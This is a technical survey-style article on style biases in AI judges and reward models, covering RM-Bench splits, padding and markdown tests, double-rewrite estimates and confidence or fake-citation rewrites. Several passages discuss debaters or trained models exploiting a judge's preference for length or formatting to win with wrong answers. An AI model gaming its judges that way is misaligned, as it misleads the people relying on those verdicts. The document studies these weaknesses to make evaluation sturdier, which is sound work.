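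The invented judge shows how large this effect can be. Removing its style points leaves a margin of +0.3 in all nine pairings about Schrödinger's cat, so every verdict is right. Suppose that on another question the judge misreads the content and favours the wrong answer by 0.3 before style points are added. The style points would still make two of the three Easy verdicts right, but removing them would leave a margin of −0.3 in every pairing, so every verdict would be wrong.

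| Verdicts right, both questions | Easy | Normal | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With style points | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 9 of 18 |
| Without style points | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 9 of 18 |

Hard accuracy has tripled, although the judge doesn't understand either question any better. If the judge read more than half of the questions correctly, total accuracy would also rise, because style would change more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

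By the same reasoning, perfectly removing an additive style preference brings Easy and Hard accuracy to the Normal level. Wang and colleagues' original model would then score 70.6% on all three splits. Its accuracy would rise by 28.2 points on Hard, fall by 17.0 on Easy and rise by 3.7 overall, with no change in how well it judges content. Their actual gain on Hard was about half as large.

Shinoda and colleagues tested two length corrections on RM-Bench, and their results follow this pattern closely.

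| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Local regression made GRM's three scores almost equal. It over-corrected FsfairX, which then scored higher on Hard than on Easy. Sun and colleagues saw a similar convergence when they switched off more formatting features, up to 50. The model's Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%, so it had not become better at judging content, although they concluded that it was now focusing on content.

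Normal accuracy moved slightly even under the length corrections because answers in the same style category differ in length. In the general questions, formatted answers average 489 tokens when incorrect and 423 when correct. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also notes that reward models' verbosity scores differ noticeably on Normal pairs, though they should match.

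Retraining a model or switching off some of its features can change how well it evaluates content, and for these methods Normal accuracy measures that better than Hard accuracy. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points with the three-loss target (standard error 0.4). It rose by 0.6 points with the fifteen-loss target (standard error 0.5), which could be chance. The most promising result was a 4.5-point rise on general questions with the fifteen-loss target, but that category has only 129 questions and was one of five.

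Reward models can improve on all three splits. Wang and colleagues reproduce scores of 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model from a series trained on 26 million selected preference pairs. Its Normal accuracy is 20 points higher than its 2024 predecessor's, so it is better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an overall score of 91.5% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B. Judges this accurate leave far fewer errors for a style adjustment to correct.

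### How the mix of cases changes the result

RM-Bench gives each split a weight of one third by design, not because the three situations are equally common. If accuracy within each split stays the same, accuracy on any other mix is a weighted average. With 40% Easy, 50% Normal and 10% Hard cases, the original Gemma model scores

0.4 × 87.6 + 0.5 × 70.6 + 0.1 × 42.4 = 74.6%

and the model retrained with the three-loss target scores 69.7%. With 10% Easy, 40% Normal and 50% Hard cases, retraining raises accuracy from 58.2% to 63.3%.

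| Easy / Normal / Hard cases | Original | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 50% / 10% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| One third each | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |

If half of the cases are Normal, the three-loss target improves accuracy only when Hard cases make up more than about 27% of the total. For the fifteen-loss target, 16% is enough. The three-loss target therefore mainly redistributes errors, helping some users and harming others. The fifteen-loss target improves accuracy on a wider range of mixes, but its larger drop on RewardBench 2 suggests that RM-Bench's splits miss some of what changed.

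An analyst who knows where a judge will be used should weight the splits by how often they occur there. A judge that marks ordinary answers may see many more Easy cases than Hard ones, because thorough answers are often both longer and better. Protecting that judge against rare cases makes it wrong more often. But the natural mix is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people preferred the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, though those people may have favoured length itself. The mix also varies greatly with the material. Longer answers were usually worse in RewardBench and almost always better in JudgmentBench.

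### Judging by the worst split

The natural mix of cases is a poor guide if people or models can change it to suit the judge. For example, a debater defending a wrong answer can learn to write at length, which can make cases that were rare in the test data common. This is the argument for comparing judges by their accuracy on the worst split. Both of Wang and colleagues' retrained models clearly improve on that measure. The lowest of the three scores rises from 42.4% to 56.6% with the three-loss target and to 52.6% with the fifteen-loss target.

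Machine learning researchers have long faced the same choice, because a classifier that relies on a superficial cue can be accurate on average but fail on the group of examples where the cue misleads. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes training a model to minimise its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. With strong regularization, this raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in three applications and kept average accuracy high. Reducing failures on the worst group therefore does not always require a large loss of accuracy on common cases.

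An average can also rise while accuracy on the worst split falls. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changes how reward models combine information from different parts of an answer. For a reward model based on Phi-3.5-mini, this raised the overall RM-Bench score from 58.0% to 59.8%. Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0%, so the model probably became better at judging content. But it also came to rely more on style, and Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. At that accuracy, a debater who could make a wrong answer look more elaborate than the right one would win about four times in five.

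Hard accuracy may also matter for models trained against a judge. Liu and colleagues compared four chat models, each trained with a different reward model. The chat models whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy on general questions lost less of their score when a separate benchmark controlled for style. Four models are too few to show that Hard accuracy was the cause.

The worst-split argument is weaker if both debaters can choose their style. Suppose, as a simple game, that each can write plainly or elaborately with equal ease. With the original Gemma model as judge, writing elaborately raises the correct side's chance of winning from 70.6% to 87.6% against a plain opponent, and from 42.4% to 70.6% against an elaborate one. The incorrect side also does better by writing elaborately, so both do, every debate becomes a Normal case, and the judge is right 70.6% of the time. The model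 retrained with the three-loss target still favours elaborate answers, so both sides would make the same choice and accuracy would be 69.1%, slightly lower than with the original model.

Hard accuracy matters most when only the wrong side uses the style the judge favours. This could happen if the honest debater were told to be brief, or if only its opponent had trained against this judge. Nobody has measured how often this happens in real debates.

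RM-Bench's worst split is a worst case only for length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues found a reward model that preferred code without any explanation, a bias the benchmark does not cover, and Fein and colleagues found that strong reward models favoured the styles of particular AI models. Sun and colleagues tested politeness by adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect answers in 200 mathematics and programming pairs. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off features related to politeness raised it to 66.0%. They did not add the phrases to correct answers, where politeness would favour the right side, so a judge that had begun to penalise politeness would also have passed the test.

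## Padded and reformatted answers, and the problem of holding content fixed

Tests such as RM-Bench assume that a rewriter can change an answer's style and leave its content alone. The rewriter is usually an AI model, and it tends to make other changes too, such as correcting spelling or adding information. If the judge then reverses its verdict, one of these side effects may be the cause. In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik tested AI judges on pairs of answers with supposedly equal content. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) rewrote each answer twice so that the side effects would cancel. Neither study tested judges on debates.

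### Pairs that should end in a tie

Soumik built pairs in which neither answer deserves to win, so the expected verdict is a tie and any consistent preference counts as bias. The *signed bias score* measures that preference:

b = share of verdicts for the target answer − share of verdicts for the other answer

The target is the longer answer in the padding test and the formatted answer in the markdown test. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the target minus the share in which it picks the other answer. For example, a judge that picks the target in 50% of pairs, picks the other answer in 20% and calls the rest ties scores +0.30. Scores range from −1, if the judge always picks the other answer, to +1, if it always picks the target.

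For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions and then expanded each answer without adding new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. For the markdown test, Gemini wrote 50 answers in both markdown and plain prose, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Soumik also checked whether judges still reward real completeness by taking 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cutting each to about 40% of its length. In this test, judges should prefer the complete answer.

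| Judge | Padding score (50 pairs) | Markdown score (50 pairs, both orders) | Complete answer preferred (25 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |

The padding scores differ even in sign, but the samples are small. If Claude Sonnet 4 called no ties, its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer 28 times and the longer one 22 times. A judge with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24, the same calculation gives 12%. Chance is a poor explanation for Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's padding scores, and for the four large markdown scores. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and all five models are now well behind the leading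 ones.

A judge that liked length would also prefer the complete answer, so the truncation test does not rule out a length bias in Llama or the two Gemini models. The test is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They showed no clear preference for padding but nearly always chose the complete answer, which means they were not just insensitive to length.

The padding test is flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer in those pairs. A judge that always preferred the original would therefore score −0.36 (16 verdicts for the longer answer and 34 for the shorter).

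A tie may also be the wrong verdict. If the added text is filler, a reader may reasonably prefer the shorter answer, so a slightly negative score is not a fault. If the elaboration makes the answer easier to follow, the longer version may deserve to win. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by padding answers with sentences they already contain. The padded copy is then strictly worse, so the right verdict is known. A small Qwen 2.5 model chose the padded copy in 3 of 40 verdicts in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi, based on ten original answers in each language. However, a debater is more likely to pad an argument with plausible elaboration than with repeated sentences.

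### When a preference for formatting counts as bias

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, which could explain why the judges' preference for it varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 verdicts on mathematics and all 20 on factual questions, but had no overall preference on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Headings and lists probably help more in a technical explanation than in a story, but a style adjustment with one coefficient for formatting would treat both kinds of writing the same way.

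To find out whether readers share the preference, Soumik and one volunteer chose the version they would rather read and use in 30 of the markdown pairs. They picked markdown 63% and 50% of the time, for a combined rate of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share, and by that definition four of the five judges are biased.

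There were only two human raters, and one of them had designed the study. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen independently at the same rates. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who had picked the first answer every time. The comparison with people understates Llama's preference for markdown, because the raters always chose a side, whereas Llama rated about a quarter of the pairs as ties. It chose markdown in 22 of the 23 pairs it did decide.

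A gap between 97% and 57% could arise even if the judge and the readers gave formatting the same weight. Suppose that formatting adds 0.1 points to an answer's score for both, and that the difference between two answers' scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the judge and 0.5 for the readers. When content is equal, the judge picks the formatted answer Φ(0.1/0.05) = 98% of the time and the readers pick it Φ(0.1/0.5) = 58% of the time, only because the judge is more consistent. If the plain answer's content were better by 0.2 points, this judge would choose the plain answer 98% of the time. Pairs with equal content show the direction and consistency of a preference, but measuring its weight requires pairs that differ in content, such as those in RM-Bench.

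An earlier study, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used pairs of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of 500 mathematics and science questions, and an AI model then lengthened one of the two without improving it. The six judges kept their verdicts in 88% to 98% of cases, compared with 97% to 99.9% when they judged the unchanged answers a second time. Beyond this ordinary inconsistency, padding reversed about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts and about 11% of Qwen2-72B's.

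Changing the emotional tone had a much larger effect, and the judges kept only 65% to 80% of their verdicts. In one of the study's examples, the altered answer adds that a numerical comparison "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". Most people would call that a worse answer to a mathematics question, so a judge that marks it down is hardly biased.

Whether a preference for formatting is a bias depends on what the judge has to decide. If the judge is deciding which answer is more useful, ease of reading is a merit, and only a preference beyond what it justifies is bias. A judge of a debate has to decide which side is right, and a tidy layout is not evidence of that. But good formatting may help the judge follow a correct argument, in which case removing the credit for it could be an over-correction.

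### Remedies scored against human preference

Soumik compared nine ways of running the judges, including a plain baseline, and scored them mainly by how often the verdicts matched human preferences in 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The most successful remedy asked the judge to reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria. The judge did this twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and the result was a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table shows results before and after this remedy. The last column gives agreement with the labels in LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better.

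| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | Padding score | LLMBar agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | −0.12 → +0.14 | 74.0% → 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 | 66.5% → 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | −0.04 → +0.28 | 73.4% → 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 | 83.5% → 76.5% |

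Agreement with people rose by at least 4.5 points for three of the five judges, but four of the five moved towards favouring the longer answer. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang report in *JudgeSense* (2026) that MT-Bench voters chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so the two results may be connected.

On MT-Bench, 24% of Soumik's human labels were ties, so a tie is often the correct verdict. On LLMBar a tie is never correct, so a remedy that turns disagreements into ties throws away some correct verdicts, and Llama lost 13 points there. Step-by-step reasoning without the reversed order did better, raising Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and lowering its markdown score from +0.68 to +0.49. Agreement with preference votes would not have revealed the advantage of using step-by-step reasoning alone, because the combined remedy worked better for Claude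 on MT-Bench.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of an answer, such as length, when everything else stays the same. The simplest estimate, the average score of long answers minus that of short ones, would also include the effects of other differences between the two groups, such as accuracy or spelling.

Rewriting removes much of this problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to shorten each long answer and lengthen each short one without changing anything else. It still made other changes, and nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was supposed to alter. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of better spelling.

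Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, which restores the original length but keeps the corrected spelling. Let R be the reward model's score, and let S(y) and L(y) be the shortened and lengthened versions of an answer y. The two estimates of the effect of being long are:

| Original answer | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Long | R(y) − R(S(y)) | R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)) |
| Short | R(L(y)) − R(y) | R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))) |

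The final estimate is the average over all answers. In the double-rewrite comparison, the rewriter produces both texts, so both have its usual corrections.

Suppose that being long truly adds 0.3 points to a score and that GPT-4o's spelling corrections add 0.5:

| Original answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
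| Long | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Short | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

The single-rewrite estimate is wrong for both answers, and for the long one it has the wrong sign. With equal numbers of long and short answers, the two errors would cancel and the average would be the correct 0.3. If 80% of the answers were long, the average would be 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and length would seem to have no effect on the reward. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.3 for any mix of long and short answers.

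One original answer in the study, about first-person shooter games, is informal and lacks capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM gave it 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version, in polished prose, scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that text scored 0.147. Comparing the longer version with the original (a single rewrite) gives a length effect of 0.038, while comparing it with the shortened version (a double rewrite) gives 0.007. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples of length rewrites, and the differences average 0.019 for single rewrites and 0.002 for double rewrites. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from tidying the prose.

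### Tests with a known effect

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed attributes whose true effect they could predict. In one experiment, they tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6 with its typos. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. After a second rewrite restored the initial vowel, the score was still −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.

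The same happened on average. As the researchers added more typos, both the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should depend on whether a review is positive and hardly at all on its length. The researchers selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The comparison of averages then gave a large estimate for the effect of length. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

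On several leading reward models, where the true effects are unknown, comparing averages gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be largely an artefact of comparing averages. The company NCSOFT developed one of these models to try to remove biases, including length bias, from the FsfairX model. Judging by double rewriting, the new model reduced length bias less than it had appeared to, and may have come to penalise complexity.

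A style adjustment that uses a length coefficient estimated from ordinary scores may therefore remove several times the judge's actual response to length. Double rewriting could supply a better coefficient without any labels.

### When the side effects do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that an answer GPT-4o has shortened is, on average, as well spelled and as formal as one it has lengthened. The second is that the side effects add to the score independently of the attribute under test. The score is then f(length) + g(side features), and g has the same average, ḡ, after every rewrite. For an originally long answer, the expected difference is

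[f(long) + ḡ] − [f(short) + ḡ] = f(long) − f(short)

which is the effect of length alone.

The first assumption fails if GPT-4o adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. If headings add 0.2 points and length adds 0.3, the double-rewrite estimate for length is 0.5, which wrongly includes the effect of headings. A more serious case appears in the study's sentiment rewrites. To make one answer negative, GPT-4o changed what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do for a student to what it is "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making the answer positive again brought the score back to 0.109. The double-rewrite estimate of 0.070 is as large as the single-rewrite one because the meaning changed back along with the sentiment. A judge that scored only accuracy would also have lowered the score and then raised it again.

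A change in content can cancel out if it survives the second rewrite. One original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When GPT-4o made the reply more positive, it added an explanation of the service of that name, and the explanation remained after GPT-4o made the tone negative again. The single-rewrite estimate was 0.031, and the double-rewrite estimate was 0.014.

The first assumption also excludes side effects that build up with each rewrite. Correcting typos doesn't build up, because a second correction finds nothing left to fix. But if every rewrite loses a detail worth 0.1 points, the second rewrite is missing two details and the first is missing one. For an originally long answer, the estimate is then 0.2 instead of 0.3.

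The second assumption fails when the effect of length on the score depends on spelling. A judge might mark down all badly spelled answers equally and reward length only in well-spelled ones. If the originals are full of typos, making them longer would not change their scores. The double-rewrite estimate would still be +0.3, because both texts in the comparison are free of typos. It would measure how the judge treats text in GPT-4o's style, which may be what an analyst needs if AI models write all the arguments, but not if people write them.

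### Checking the rewrites

*VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine several judges, divides the effect of an imperfect rewrite into the intended change in style, accidental changes in content, other side effects, and noise in the judge. Double rewriting deals mainly with side effects that are the same in both directions, and accidental changes in content need a separate check.

The safest way to hold content fixed is to leave the answer's wording unchanged. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four of the seven kinds of change insert a fixed statement and keep the answer identical. A statement that the response had undergone careful revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.41 to 1.15 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the benchmark. Differences in the answers cannot explain this increase. But such statements do not test how the judge responds to the way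 an answer is written. When the researchers had a model rewrite the prose, they asked people to check that the quality had stayed the same. Formatting is easier to isolate because a program can remove markdown symbols without changing the words. Soumik's markdown and prose versions both came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may also differ in wording.

AI models can check rewrites more cheaply than people can. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two models scored, from 1 to 10, how well rewrites of 50 pairs of responses made the intended change and preserved the rest. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, so it could easily miss changes it habitually makes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used models from three separate families to write the edits, verify them and judge the results. People decided whether each edit changed the correct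 verdict.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs to content. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which tests judges of research ideas, treats confidence as part of presentation. For Chen and colleagues, deleting a hedge can change the content, because their judges decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Whether an edit preserves content therefore depends on the question the judge has to answer.

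Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing in the prompt has changed, so Ye and colleagues measured how often judges repeat their own verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues did the same when they reworded the instructions to 25 judges, and they warn that subtracting this inconsistency can mislead. Suppose one judge repeats its verdict 99% of the time and keeps it after rewording 90% of the time, a loss of nine points. Another repeats its verdict 55% of the time and keeps it after rewording 52% of the time, a loss of three points. The second judge seems more stable because it was already so inconsistent that rewording could lower its score only a little. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the difference when a judge repeats fewer than 90% of its verdicts.

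Small defects in a text can also push verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judged social bias by deciding whether a response to a question about a stereotype pointed to one person, to another or to neither. The researchers put typos into about 30% of the words in 3,822 responses. Llama 3.1 8B switched from "neither" to a person 240 times and from a person to "neither" only twice. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24, a difference that could easily be chance.

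Typos made the weaker judge find bias in responses it had considered neutral. They can also distort a style test, although the bias here is different from a preference for style. If only one version of an answer has typos, a judge that is sensitive to them may show a consistent preference unrelated to the feature under test. Ryu and colleagues did not have people check that the noisy responses kept their meaning. Some typos fell in the names that the judge had to match with the two people, so part of the effect may come from lost information.

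### Judges that react to nothing

A judge that always returns the same verdict, without reading the answers, passes every test in which only style changes. If it always calls a tie, all of its signed bias scores are zero. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They propose measuring two quantities together:

- *invariance*, the share of edits that preserve the correct verdict after which the judge's verdict stays the same
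- *sensitivity*, the share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the judge's verdict changes

A judge that never changes its verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, so both judges would average 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that neither quantity limits the other, so even perfect results on style tests don't show whether a judge notices changes in content.

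Researchers tested seven judges on scientific claims. A typical edit to the content extended a claim about one river basin to all basins, which the evidence did not support. At settings where the judges were highly stable, their verdicts stayed the same after nearly 95% of the edits that should not have mattered (invariance 0.945), but also after 68% of those that should have (sensitivity 0.319).

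Soumik's judges detected missing content far more often, choosing the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. The tasks, judges and size of the change all differ, and the loss of 60% of an answer is much easier to detect than a broader claim in one phrase. A decisive error in a debate may be as small as that phrase. KC's benchmark includes a subtler test that changes the numbers in an answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines changes in layout, wording and length with edits that reverse the meaning, which should lead a reliable judge to reverse its decision.

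A faulty test can fail to detect an unresponsive judge even when the correct answers are known. The first version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark. Their consistency score still does not measure accuracy, so a judge that is wrong about every item in the same way gets the maximum of 1.0.

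Sensitivity also depends on how readily a judge changes its verdict. A judge that needs strong evidence before calling a claim exaggerated will ignore more edits of both kinds, which raises its invariance and lowers its sensitivity. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each judge for a graded score, choose the cut-off themselves, and compare judges at similar levels of invariance.

A style adjustment can make the same trade. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict after 80 of 100 style edits and changes it after 60 of 100 content edits. After an adjustment, it keeps its verdict after 95 of the style edits but changes it after only 35 of the content edits. A test that used only style edits would show a clear improvement, although the judge now misses 65 of the 100 content changes instead of 40.

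## Confident wrong answers against hedged right ones

A judge can ignore changes in style and still pick the wrong answer, so a style test is more informative when one answer is known to be correct. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* by making wrong answers sound certain and right answers sound tentative. Two simple instructions made AI judges more accurate on it. However, the tentative answer was always the right one, so a judge that only began to favour tentative answers would also have improved. An older benchmark, EMBER, adds certainty and doubt to both right and wrong answers, so researchers can use it to distinguish better judgment from a preference for tentative answers. This evidence comes from judging answers and explanations, not debates.

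### Rewriting both answers

Yin and colleagues built three sets of 500 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. For the confidence and authority sets they used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The formatting set uses solutions to school mathematics problems from MR-GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote both answers in every pair:

| Set | Wrong answer | Right answer |
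|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Emphatic certainty ("It is an indisputable fact that...") | Tentative wording |
| Authority | Invented studies and academic jargon | No citations |
| Formatting | Headings, typeset equations and a boxed result | Plain text |

The researchers randomised which answer came first. They also read 50 examples from each set and confirmed that the rewrites sounded natural and kept the original facts. Even if all 50 passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or 30 pairs in 500. One of their printed examples is a possible failure, because the "hedged" right answer says without hedging that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death.

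The authority rewrites change more than style. One wrong answer cites a 2021 study by Sokolov et al. for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. The citation adds evidence if the study is real and another false claim if it is invented. In another pair, the right answer ends with "not totally sure though", so the authority set sometimes varies confidence too.

### A warning and a second pass

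The usual prompt asks the judge to pick the correct answer and already tells it to avoid bias in general. Yin and colleagues tested two additions:

- *A warning.* The prompt describes the specific bias before the judge decides. For confidence, it tells the judge not to penalise expressions of doubt and to consider only the factual content.
- *A second pass.* The judge first decides with the usual prompt. It then receives its own verdict and a description of the bias, reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict, and decides again.

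Both remedies are instructions to the judge, and neither estimates a coefficient or subtracts a style term. The judge may respond by reading the content more carefully, discounting confident wording, or favouring the other side. The table gives the percentage of right answers chosen.

| Set | Judge | Usual prompt | Warning | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
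| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

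On the confidence set, Claude's gain from the second pass was only two verdicts, which could easily be chance. The other two gains are harder to attribute to chance. The second pass cut gpt-oss-120b's errors from 38 to 19. Even in the least favorable case, where it corrected all 38 wrong verdicts and introduced 19 new errors, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01. Gemma's errors fell from 36 to 19, and the same calculation gives about 0.02.

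Invented citations lowered accuracy far more than confident wording did. Gemma chose the right answer only about half the time on the authority set, compared with 93% on the confidence set. Both sets come from TruthfulQA, so gaps in Gemma's knowledge are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The warning worked better than the second pass against false authority. Claude initially got 106 of these pairs wrong. The second pass corrected 28 of those verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. The warning corrected 62 and, going by its final accuracy of 90.6%, made three correct ones wrong. When the second pass failed, the judge typically recognised that a citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice had been unbiased because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

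The warning lowered all three formatting scores by two to four verdicts each. Yin and colleagues ran nearly the same second pass twice with Claude, and the results differed by up to four verdicts, so none of these losses is clear evidence of harm. The second pass raised all three formatting scores, but it also gave the judge another chance to work through the mathematics. Asking the judge to reconsider without mentioning bias, as a control, would show how much of the gain came from the extra reasoning.

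### One-sided and mirrored tests

In all three sets, the wrong answer in every pair has the stylistic advantage, which makes every pair Hard in RM-Bench's terms. A judge that always chose the hedged answer would therefore score 100% on the confidence set, but 0% on a *mirrored* set, where the right answers sound certain and the wrong ones tentative.

A judge unsure of the facts could take the warning as a hint to pick the tentative side. The warning includes the sentence "Overconfidence can mask falsehoods" and an instruction not to mark down doubt, but no instruction against marking down certainty.

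To detect this, a test needs both right and wrong answers, with confident and hedged examples of each. In the invented example below, a judge starts with a mild preference for confident answers. One remedy removes the preference and another reverses it. The figures are percentages of right verdicts.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Before | Preference removed | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
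| Hedged | Confident | 92 | 95 | 97 |
| Confident | Hedged | 97 | 95 | 92 |
| Confident | Confident | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Hedged | Hedged | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.8 |

Yin and colleagues measured only the first row. Reversing the preference is the better remedy if we judge by that row alone, but it only replaces one bias with its opposite. The two rows with matching styles correspond to RM-Bench's Normal pairs, where a gain suggests that the judge is evaluating content better.

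Yin and colleagues also required the judge to choose a side, which can hide another kind of over-correction. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) allowed ties in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a study of answers with citations and source labels. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the plain one supported it fully and the one with citations left out a step. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs.

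Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer every time. When the prompt told it to put correctness first, use completeness only to break ties and ignore citation formatting, it chose the plain answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. The judge had shown no preference for citations in these pairs, so the warning only made it less able to see a real difference. If it had been forced to choose, it would have guessed correctly on some of those ties. Zhao and colleagues also included pairs in which the answer with citations was correct, but the confidence test had no equivalent reversed case.

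### Certainty and doubt on either side

EMBER, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, covers all four combinations. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions. It then produced three versions of each response: one with a phrase of certainty such as "undoubtedly", one with a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure", and one with neither. The phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind in language models' output, and people checked that they fitted naturally. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine combinations.

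Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct response, as a percentage. All five judges are old models, so the results show how judges behaved in 2024.

| Judge | Both plain | Right confident, wrong hedged | Right hedged, wrong confident | Right hedged, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
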